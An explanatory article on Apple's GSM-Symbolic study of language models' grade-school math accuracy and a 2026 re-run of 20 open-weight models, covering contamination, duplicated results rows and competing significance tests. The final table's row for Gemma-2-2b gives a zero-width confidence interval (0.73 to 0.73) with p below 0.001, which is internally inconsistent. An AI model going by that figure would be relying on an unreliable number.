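# Do the GSM-Symbolic findings on mathematical reasoning hold up when many open-weight language models are tested again?

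## What GSM-Symbolic tested and what its authors concluded

GSM-Symbolic is a set of grade-school mathematics questions for testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of it. Researchers at Apple released it in October 2024 with a paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 questions from a well-known public test, changed the names and numbers, and found that most models then gave fewer correct answers. From this and several related results, they concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training text and not reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the same models and disputed the statistics behind that conclusion. The Apple paper makes several claims, and some could be right even if others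 are wrong.

### GSM8K and the problem of a public test

The well-known test is GSM8K, short for "Grade School Math 8K". Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had people write about 8,500 word problems, split into 7,473 for training models and 1,319 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps and needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The team estimated that under 2% of the problems contain a serious error, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all the others. The team also tried to avoid problems that differ only in superficial details, so that success on the test questions would require more than recognising a familiar form.

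GSM8K was a hard test in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results and guessed that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to reach 80%. Three years later, Google's Gemma2-9b scored 85.3% with about nine billion, roughly a million times fewer. Better training could explain this, but so could contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. GSM8K's questions and answers are on the public internet, and developers train their models largely on text from there.

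*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the term *benchleaking* for test questions entering the training data. To test for it on GSM8K, the researchers showed each model a few solved problems and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test set, which were not in its prompt. It reproduced 80.1% of the test questions in full, each with the correct final answer. Three other models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. These results are evidence that GSM8K leaks into training data, but all four models are much newer than any Apple tested, so the results don't show how much of it any particular 2024 model had seen.

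One way to check whether a high score comes from memory is to change the questions and see whether the score drops. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tried this in a controlled setting with MATH, a harder test made up of competition problems. They trained small models on text that contained from zero to 3,162 copies of the test. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. It fell that far because these models, which had at most 344 million parameters, could not do the mathematics at all without copying. A model with some skill and some memory of the test should show a smaller drop, which is harder to tell apart from noise.

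### How the testing works

Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are given in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 74% is a drop of 6 points. Only the final number is graded, so a model gets full credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and no credit for an otherwise correct solution with an arithmetic mistake at the end.

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a common format, the standard prompt, which opens with an instruction to solve the questions step by step and then gives eight worked examples. Researchers call these examples "shots", so this is "8-shot" testing. Each solution begins "Let's think step by step" and ends with the final answer. The prompt then gives the question that the model has to solve, followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues from there.

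Asking a model for written steps, or "chain of thought", greatly improves its accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters to give only the answer, it scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% with the steps.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model except OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, whose interface did not allow it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. The same question should then get the same answer on every run, so random choices in a model's output cannot explain a difference in its scores on two sets of questions.

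### Turning one question into fifty

A template is a GSM8K question with variables in place of its names and numbers. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about Sophie, who gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls.

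Here is what the template does to each part of the question:

| Part of the question | In GSM8K | In the template |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Sophie | any name from a list |
| Relative | nephew | nephew, cousin or brother |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

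The numbers of blocks, animals, rings and balls must add up to the total, and a program picks values that satisfy this condition. For example, it might pick 40 blocks, 25 animals, 60 rings and 120 balls, for a total of 245, which gives a new question whose answer is 120. The template's solution uses the same variables, so the program can fill in the correct working too. Other templates have divisibility conditions so that the answer is a whole number. The team meant to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K because it wanted to test logic, not arithmetic, but the ranges in this example go well above the numbers in the original question about Sophie.

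It is easy to make mistakes when writing templates, and Mirzadeh and colleagues describe several checks. Software confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template, that those values satisfied the template's conditions, and that they led to the original answer. After generating the questions, the team read ten random samples per template, 1,000 in all. After testing the models, the team did another manual review of any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

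The team based its templates on 100 questions chosen at random from the GSM8K test set (the originals). It generated 50 variants of each original, 5,000 in total, and arranged them in 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every original in each set. Each model therefore has one score on the originals and 50 scores on the variants, from which an average and a spread can be calculated.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Twenty-one were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Nine of these came from Google's Gemma family, five from Microsoft's Phi family, five from the French company Mistral and two from Meta's Llama family. Most of the open-weight models are small, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's own service.

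### The five claims

GSM-Symbolic first reports that a model's score changes from one set of variants to the next, although every set requires the same 100 chains of reasoning. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a reason to distrust any single GSM8K score and proposed treating a model's performance as a distribution.

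The team also found that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than the centre of their variant scores, often by more than one standard deviation. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the variants, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The team offers contamination as one explanation.

The paper's chart of these drops, which range from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for an early Mistral model, measures them from each model's score on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions rather than its score on the 100 originals. Gemma2-9b-it drops 6.2 points by this method, but 7.9 points when measured from the originals. The choice of baseline can even change the direction of the result. On the variants, o1-mini scores 0.6 points below its full-test score but 1.5 points above its score on the originals.

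Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names. The team tested this with further sets of questions in which only the names or only the numbers changed. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the original questions and averaged 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Llama3-8b-instruct stayed between 74% and 76% throughout. Mirzadeh and colleagues still found it "striking and concerning" that scores varied at all when only names changed, because they would not expect this of a pupil who understood the mathematics.

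The fourth claim is about longer questions. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first ten minutes. The team made an easier version by deleting the price cut, a harder one by adding a second cut after 25 minutes, and a harder one still by adding a 25% discount on bills over $10. As the number of clauses increased, average accuracy fell and the spread between sets grew. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell steeply, from 87.6% on the easiest version to 44.8% on the hardest. The team thought accuracy fell faster than the number of reasoning steps grew, but acknowledged that an extra clause may not add exactly one step.

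The paper's last and best-remembered claim is that adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowers models' accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses of this kind to their templates and named the resulting test GSM-NoOp, because the clauses call for no operation. Accuracy fell for every model, by "up to 65%" in the paper's words. That figure is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, which fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, a relative drop of more than three quarters. The smallest drop on the paper's chart was o1-preview's, at 17.5 points.

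### The inference about reasoning

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. This idea is broader than contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions themselves and so scores higher on the originals. A pattern-matching model in the Apple team's sense may never have seen those questions, but it matches them to the most similar material in its training data and follows the steps there. The team allowed that such matching can be fairly abstract and goes beyond memorising words. It would explain the kiwi mistake, because the training data probably held many problems in which a remark like the one about the five small kiwis did call for subtraction.

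The paper's conclusions depend on what counts as reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which a human or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Without the word "novel", the definition would also cover reciting a solution or imitating steps seen before. They also connect reasoning with the ability to apply known steps to longer inputs, break a problem into smaller ones, and combine steps to solve something new.

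They later spelled out what they would expect from a true reasoner, in an appendix answering critics of their statistics. Take an original question *o* and a version *x* in which only the names are different. Someone who really understands *o* should always get *x* right, and someone who fails *o* should always fail *x*:

P(*x* correct | *o* correct) = 1 and P(*x* correct | *o* wrong) = 0.

The appendix illustrates this with a student who can do all grade-school mathematics but no high-school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, this student scores 50% every time, whereas scores from tossing a coin for each question would vary. Gemma2-9b did not show the student's pattern. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that people also make slips, but believe these are very rare on questions this simple. They admit that they should have stated these assumptions more clearly at the start.

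The paper became famous partly because it appeared only weeks after OpenAI introduced o1-preview as a model that could reason. The Decoder presented it as a challenge to that claim in *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, endorsed the paper in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning* and quoted senior author Mehrdad Farajtabar's statement that the team "found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". The Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think* (2024) opened with the kiwi question.

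## Running the same open-weight models again

In 2026 Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open-weight models on the same 100 original questions and 5,000 variants, using the same standard prompt. Nineteen of the 20 again scored lower on the variants. The average drop was 5.3 points, close to the 5.9 points for these 20 models in 2024. Some individual models' results changed much more. Gemma-7b dropped 24.4 points in 2024 but only 0.3 in the re-run. Most of the largest mismatches involve rows of the 2024 results table that repeat another model's figures.

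### Models, versions and hardware

Długosz and colleagues re-ran only the comparison between the original questions and their variants. They did not repeat the tests that lengthened the questions, added irrelevant clauses, or changed only the names or only the numbers.

The team also left out five of the 25 models. Four were OpenAI's, which they skipped for technical and economic reasons. The fifth was Microsoft's Phi-3-small, because they could not get Flash Attention, a fast method for one of a language model's main computations, to work for it on their hardware. Leaving out Phi-3-small probably matters little, since its drop in 2024 was 5.3 points, close to the average. Leaving out the OpenAI models matters more, because they were the four strongest models in the 2024 study and dropped by only 1.3 points on average. The re-run therefore covers the models that had shown more of the effect.

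The remaining 20 models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Fourteen of them form seven pairs, each with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version of it, which has been trained further to follow requests. Developers mark instruction-tuned models with "it" or "Instruct" in the name.

Długosz and colleagues downloaded every model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers can replace a model's files there without changing its name, so the name alone does not identify the version tested. They therefore list a commit ID for each model, a code that identifies the exact version of its files, so that anyone can repeat the 2026 test on identical models. Mirzadeh and colleagues recorded no versions for the 2024 test, so nobody can be sure of repeating it on identical models. The re-run used the most recent versions.

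The team's experiments, including later ones with other prompts, took about 1,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA A40 and V100 processors. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an earlier statistical critique published in ICLR Blogposts, includes small-scale experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that critique in their appendix.

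### Finding the answer in a response

A model responds with a passage of text, and a program has to find the number to grade. To make this easier, the standard prompt includes eight worked examples that end with the same wording. In the first, a grove has 15 trees and will have 21 once the workers finish planting. The solution subtracts 15 from 21 and ends with "The final answer is 6." A model that follows this pattern will end with the same words and its own number.

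The program looks for that phrase followed by a number. If it finds no match, it takes the last number in the response, as in the 2024 study. A response with no number counts as wrong.

Taking the last number as the answer can misgrade a response. Suppose a model correctly works out that Sophie's tube held 14 bouncy balls, omits the closing phrase, and adds that she now has 62 toys. The program reads 62 and marks the response wrong. It can also give credit to a rambling response that happens to end on the right number. Some models continue past their answer and write a new question in the style of the prompt. Mirzadeh and colleagues stopped a model once it began a new question, and a program that missed this point could pick up a number from that question.

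Some responses contain no usable answer. One variant of the Sophie question gives Valeria 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and a total of 238 toys after she buys the balls, so the answer is 90. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 to get −80, and gave as its final answer that the problem contained an error. No number follows the closing phrase, so the rule falls back on −80, which the model did not give as its answer. The response is wrong either way.

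On a question about hiring a car for six hours, with the first hour free and a higher price after the first paid hour, Phi-2 kept doubling the price every hour. It had reached the forty-sixth paid hour, at a price of about two quintillion dollars, when the response broke off. The last number in a response like this depends on where the text stops.

In Długosz and colleagues' tally of errors under the standard prompt, 9% were wrong answers that the grading program read from the last number in the response. It is unclear how many of these were correct solutions that the program misread. But misgrading lowers a model's score on both sets of questions, so it distorts the drop in score between them only if it is more common on one set.

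The same caution applies to empty responses. Phi-2 gave no answer to a considerable number of questions, but only under the standard prompt. It also had by far the largest drop in the re-run. If the empty responses were more common on the variants, some of that drop would reflect a failure to respond rather than a failure at mathematics. A total count of empty responses cannot show whether they were.

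### The scores under the standard prompt

The table gives each model's accuracy in the re-run and the change from originals to variants, with the 2024 change for comparison. A minus sign means the model scored lower on the variants. Gemma-2-2b is a second-generation Gemma model with two billion parameters and is different from the older Gemma-2b.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Change (points) | Change in 2024 (points) |
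|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | −7.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-2b-it | 10.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-7b | 48.0 | 47.7 | −0.3 | −24.4 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | −8.2 | −7.4 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 24.0 | 20.9 | −3.1 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 42.0 | 41.8 | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | −7.9 | −7.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 86.0 | 82.6 | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 90.0 | 87.6 | −2.4 | −3.7 |
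| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | −20.3 | −11.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.0 | 78.7 | −1.3 | −4.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 91.0 | 88.2 | −2.8 | −6.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 38.0 | 33.0 | −5.0 | −6.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | −8.5 | −11.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33.0 | 35.5 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 52.0 | 45.3 | −6.7 | −6.0 |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0 | 75.1 | −6.9 | −6.0 |
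| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | −7.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0 | 69.9 | −7.1 | +0.6 |

Phi-2 drops much more than any other model in the re-run. Without it, the average drop is 4.5 points, and no model drops by more than 8.5. Mistral-7B-v0.3, the only model that improved, gained 2.5 points, but two or three more correct answers on the 100 original questions would have erased that gain. Most of the individual drops are too small to rule out chance, which the next section covers.

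A drop of the same number of percentage points is a larger relative loss for a weaker model. Gemma-2b and Phi-3.5-mini both lost about seven points. Gemma-2b had answered only 19% of the original questions correctly, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5-mini lost less than a tenth.

Instruction tuning doesn't consistently reduce the drop in accuracy. The base model's accuracy fell more in four of the seven pairs, and the instruction-tuned model's fell more in the other three.

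The re-run also reproduced another finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues, that a model's score varies between sets of variants. The standard deviation of a model's 50 scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.9 points in the re-run, compared with 2.2 to 4.4 points for the same models in 2024.

### Why the scores differ from those of 2024

Długosz and colleagues' scores differed from the published ones by up to 22 points on the originals and 27 on the variants. The drops differ by only about half a point on average, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemma-7b's drop shrank by 24.1 points from one study to the other, while Llama-3-8B went from a gain of 13.6 points to a drop of 7.6. The standard deviation of the differences is 8.3 points, which is larger than the average drop.

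The team thinks the most likely cause is that the models' files on Hugging Face changed after the 2024 study. Someone could test this by running any older versions still on the site and checking whether they reproduce the 2024 scores.

Small differences in the prompt are another possible explanation. Długosz and colleagues copied the 2024 set-up as closely as they could, but an extra space at the end of the prompt would be easy to miss and can change how a model's software divides the text into tokens. They cite earlier work in which changes as small as a different letter case or separator drastically altered models' output.

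Even with greedy decoding, results can differ between laboratories. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference between two processors can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

None of these causes is needed to notice something odd in the 2024 results table. In five of the seven pairs, the base model and the instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average score on the variants and exactly the same standard deviation. In the re-run, the two models in each of these pairs are between 4 and 25 points apart on the variants:

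| Pair | Variants in 2024, both models (%) | Base model in the re-run (%) | Instruction-tuned model in the re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 8.2 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-7b | 25.6 | 47.7 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 40.1 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 79.1 | 61.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 47.4 | 69.9 |

In every pair, the 2024 figure is closer to the re-run's score for the instruction-tuned model. Some of the scores also match on other tests. The two Llama models, for example, have identical 2024 scores on the questions with irrelevant clauses, but different scores on the hardest of the longer questions (12.3% and 28.3%). The table doesn't explain the matches, and the later revision of the paper, which includes the reply to critics, has the same figures.

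Three of the pairs also have identical 2024 scores on the originals, so both models in each pair get the same drop. For Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, only the variant scores match, and these two base models have the most extreme changes in the comparison. By the table's scores, Gemma-7b drops 24.4 points, from 50.0% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants, while its instruction-tuned version drops 7.4 points, from 33.0% to the same 25.6%. Llama-3-8B appears to gain 13.6 points, from 61.0% on the originals to the 74.6% it shares with its instruction-tuned version. Neither extreme recurred in the re-run, and neither appears in the 2024 paper's chart of drops.

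The repeated figures do affect other comparisons. For example, Gemma-2-9b and its instruction-tuned version are both listed as scoring 85.3% on the full GSM8K test. In the re-run, the base model answered only 69.0% of the original questions correctly, while the instruction-tuned model answered 86.0%. The 85.3% is therefore a doubtful measure of the base model's ability.

The five base models in these pairs account for every difference of more than 11 points between the 2024 and 2026 scores. Their instruction-tuned versions score within 5 points of the 2024 figures on both sets of questions. For the ten models outside the pairs, the largest differences are 11 points on the originals and 8 on the variants. Changed files or stray spaces could still explain differences of that size. The headline differences of 22 and 27 points both come from the repeated rows, so they provide little evidence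 about how reproducible such tests are in general.

Leaving out those five base models hardly changes the average drop. For the other 15 models, it was 6.0 points in 2024 and 5.4 in the re-run. Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 had the two largest drops among these 15 in both studies. These results are decent evidence that the drop does not depend on one laboratory's set-up. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because both teams used the same questions, so if the variants are harder than the originals, they were harder in both studies.

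Even among these 15 models, the drop typically changed by about 3 points between the two studies, which is more than half its average size. Much of that change comes from scores on the original questions, where each question counts for one point. Phi-2's drop grew from 11.6 to 20.3 points mainly because it answered seven more original questions correctly, while its score on the variants fell by less than 2 points. Mistral-7B-v0.3 answered 11 fewer original questions correctly than in 2024 and lost 4.5 points on the variants, so its 4-point drop became a gain.

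## Testing whether one model's drop is more than chance

In the re-run, Gemma-2-9b answered 69 of the 100 original questions correctly and 61.1% of the 5,000 variants, a drop of 7.9 points. Whether that is more than chance depends heavily on the test. According to the test in the Apple paper, chance would almost never produce a drop this large. According to a second test, from the paper's first statistical critics, it would do so fairly often. The test that Długosz and colleagues used in 2026 gives a result between the two.

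Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same question every time, so the chance comes from the questions. A program picked the names and numbers in each variant at random, and other picks would have changed which variants the model got right. Chance affects the original questions too. Whoever wrote the question about Sophie's toys gave her 31 building blocks but could just as well have given her 34, and a model that gets one version right may get the other wrong.

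A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. To calculate a p-value, they have to decide which parts of the data could have come out differently, and the three tests differ in which parts those are.

### Treating the original score as exact

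Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of a model's 50 scores on the sets of variants differs from its score on the originals, which is treated as a fixed number.

Gemma-2-9b's 50 scores in the re-run have a standard deviation of 3.36 points. An average of 50 scores varies less than a single score by a factor of √50, so the standard error of the average (the typical size of its chance error) is 3.36 / √50, or about 0.48 points. Dividing the drop by this standard error gives t ≈ 16.6, which corresponds to a p-value below one in a billion billion.

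This is good evidence for a narrow claim, that the model's average would almost certainly not settle at 69.0% if the program kept generating variants from these 100 templates forever. But the test treats the 69% as known without error, although it is based on only one question from each template. The model could have scored 66% or 72% if a few numbers in the original questions had been different.

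As a result, the test finds almost every difference significant, including those for 18 of the 20 models in the re-run. One of the 18 is Phi-3-mini, which dropped by 1.3 points and would have shown a small gain if it had missed two more of the original questions. Another is Mistral-7B-v0.3, which did better on the variants than on the originals. Generating more variants would make the problem worse. With 5,000 sets instead of 50, a difference of a tenth of a point would count as significant.

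Mirzadeh and colleagues reported significant results for nearly all the models they plotted, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as the exceptions. Because a t-test assumes normally distributed scores, they checked that theirs were close enough. That check covers only the distribution of the 50 variant scores, so it doesn't address the uncertainty in the original score, which the test leaves out.

### Treating the originals as a sample

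Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) raised this objection in a re-analysis posted online in November 2024, within a month of the Apple paper's release. A revised version became the critique in ICLR Blogposts. They treated each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, with a probability *p* of coming up "correct" that depends on the model. The number of correct answers to *N* questions then has a variance of *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

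Gemma-2-9b answered 69 of the 100 original questions correctly, so the standard error under this assumption is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 100), or about 4.6 points, nearly ten times the standard error in the t-test. The variants add hardly any error because there are 5,000 of them. The drop of 7.9 points is therefore only 1.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.09.

This formula can mislead on a small test. If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model could never miss one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warned that error bars from this kind of approximation are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The 2024 re-analysis used Wilson intervals, which are more reliable on small tests. A 95% Wilson interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed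 score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that *p* rather than the score. For a score of 69 out of 100, the interval runs from about 59% to 77%, which includes Gemma-2-9b's 61.1% on the variants.

Ivanova and colleagues then applied Fisher's exact test to each of the 25 models in the 2024 study. The test pools a model's answers to originals and variants, then randomly reassigns the labels "original" and "variant". It calculates how often this would split right and wrong answers at least as unevenly as the real labels do. The calculation uses exact counting and does not assume a normal distribution.

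Only four models had a significant difference. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama-3-8B did better. For the other 21, the difference could have been due to chance.

Two of those four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, depend on the repeated figures in the 2024 results table, and neither recurred in the re-run. That leaves Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. On the re-run's scores, a test that treats all answers as independent gives clear evidence of a drop only for Phi-2, though a few other models come close to significance at the 5% level.

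But this approach errs in the opposite direction from the t-test. It treats the originals and the variants as unrelated sets of questions, although every variant shares its template with one of the originals. Ivanova and colleagues wrote that a separate probability for each template would be more reasonable, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published the individual answers. The first version of the critique therefore assumed that *p* was the same for every question. The revised version assumes only that *p* is an average over templates of unequal difficulty, which is more realistic but leads to the same calculation.

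### Why scores vary from one set to the next

The same coin-toss reasoning applies to the Apple paper's first claim, that a model's score varies suspiciously between sets of variants. Ivanova and colleagues replied that such variation would be surprising only if the model never made mistakes. They tested two of the models on plain additions, such as 147 + 562. Based on curves fitted to the results, Phi-3.5-mini gets about 92% of sums of two three-digit numbers right, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 99%. A model that sets up every problem correctly but sometimes adds wrong will, by chance, make more mistakes in some sets than in others.

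If Gemma-2-9b had the same 61.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The actual standard deviation is smaller, at 3.36 points. Ivanova and colleagues also found less variation than expected in the 2024 results and attributed it to the templates.

Their explanation is easy to check with a little algebra. Write *m* for the model's average accuracy and *V* for the variance of its accuracy from template to template, both as fractions. For sets with one question from each of 100 templates,

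variance of a set's score = [*m*(1 − *m*) − *V*] / 100.

If a model always solves some templates and always fails the others, *V* equals *m*(1 − *m*) and every set gets the same score. If all templates are equally hard for the model, *V* is zero and the scores vary like coin tosses. For Gemma-2-9b, a standard deviation of 3.36 points means that *V* reduces the coin-toss variance by slightly more than half. The individual answers also show large differences between templates. On 21 of the 100 templates, the model got the original and all 50 variants right, or got all 51 wrong.

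The variation between sets is somewhat informative, because it comes entirely from templates on which a model gets some versions right and others wrong. Gemma-2-9b did this on 79 of the 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues were right that such inconsistency exists, but we can't tell from the variation whether it comes from slips in arithmetic or from shallow pattern-matching.

The gaps between the best and worst sets add no information beyond the standard deviations. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Given the 2024 standard deviations, we would expect a gap of 13 or 14 points for Gemma-2-9b and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The Apple paper reported gaps of more than 12 and about 15 points, respectively.

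Its remark that original scores often lay more than one standard deviation from the centre of the variant scores is also weak evidence about any single model. Roughly a third of draws from a normal distribution do the same. (That so many models lay on the same side is a separate matter, and a more serious one.)

### Comparing questions from the same template

Originals and variants share templates, so a template's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction. A test can therefore measure how unusual a model's score on the originals is compared with its scores on other questions made from the same templates.

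A rough version of the test needs only the 50 set scores and treats the original questions as one more set. If their names and numbers were nothing special, their score should be about as far from the average as any other set's, typically 3.36 points. Their score is actually 7.9 points away, about 2.3 times as far, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. The t-test divides the same 7.9 points by 0.48, the uncertainty of an average of 50 sets, although the original questions' score comes from one set. The coin-toss calculation divides by 4.6, which includes differences in difficulty between templates that affect both scores alike.

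Długosz and colleagues had every individual answer from their re-run and could do this properly, with a mixed model. They fitted it separately for each language model, to 5,100 answers. In the notation of statistical software, it reads:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" is the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. "Id" identifies the template, and (1|Id) gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Written out in full, the model is

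log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × Variant + *u*,

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *a* sets the general level, *b* is the variant effect, and *u* is positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones. The model assumes that the values of *u* follow a normal distribution, and estimates how widely they spread. A template that a language model always gets right, or always gets wrong, tells it little about *b*. Most of the information comes from templates with mixed results.

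The odds of a correct answer are *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 80% means odds of 4, since the model is right four times for every time it is wrong. Going from an original question to a variant multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and one below 1 means the model did worse on the variants.

For Gemma-2-9b the odds ratio is 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.83. This is compatible with an average drop of only 7.9 points, because the effect of an odds ratio on accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a template's original question, an odds ratio of 0.43 lowers its chance on a variant to 30%. If its chance starts at 98%, it falls only to about 95%. Many templates are very easy or very hard for Gemma-2-9b, and its accuracy on them barely changes, so the average drop is far smaller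 than the drop on a template of medium difficulty.

The mixed model's "Variant" term covers every difference between the new and old questions, including any difference in how large the numbers are. A significant result is therefore evidence of a difference but does not identify its cause. Długosz and colleagues investigated the cause by fitting a second mixed model with number load as an extra term.

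### Resampling the templates

The mixed model also assumes that the variant effect *b* is the same for every template, which is doubtful. On eight templates, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy on the variants differed by more than 80 points from its result on the original. If accuracy fell on most of those eight, they alone could account for nearly all of the drop, and a different choice of templates might have shown no drop.

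Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping. They drew 100 templates at random from the 100 available, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept all the answers belonging to each drawn template, refitted the mixed model, and repeated the process 2,000 times. If the variant effect depends on a handful of templates, the estimates will vary a lot depending on how often those templates are drawn.

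For Gemma-2-9b, a single fit of the mixed model gives a p-value of 0.012. The bootstrap, which counts the choice of templates as a source of uncertainty, gives 0.024. This p-value is weaker evidence of a drop, but it is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop by this method, before any correction for the number of models tested. An earlier version of the paper relied on single fits and reported ten. The table lists those ten, with the single-fit figures and whether each drop was significant under the bootstrap.

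| Model | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value, single fit | Significant in the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.39 | below 0.001 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.007 | yes |
| Gemma-2b | 7.0 | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.80 | 0.009 | yes |
| Gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.83 | 0.012 | yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.86 | 0.012 | yes |
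| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.86 | 0.012 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.90 | 0.021 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 6.9 | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.93 | 0.031 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1 | 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.92 | 0.027 | no |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.73 | below 0.001 | no |

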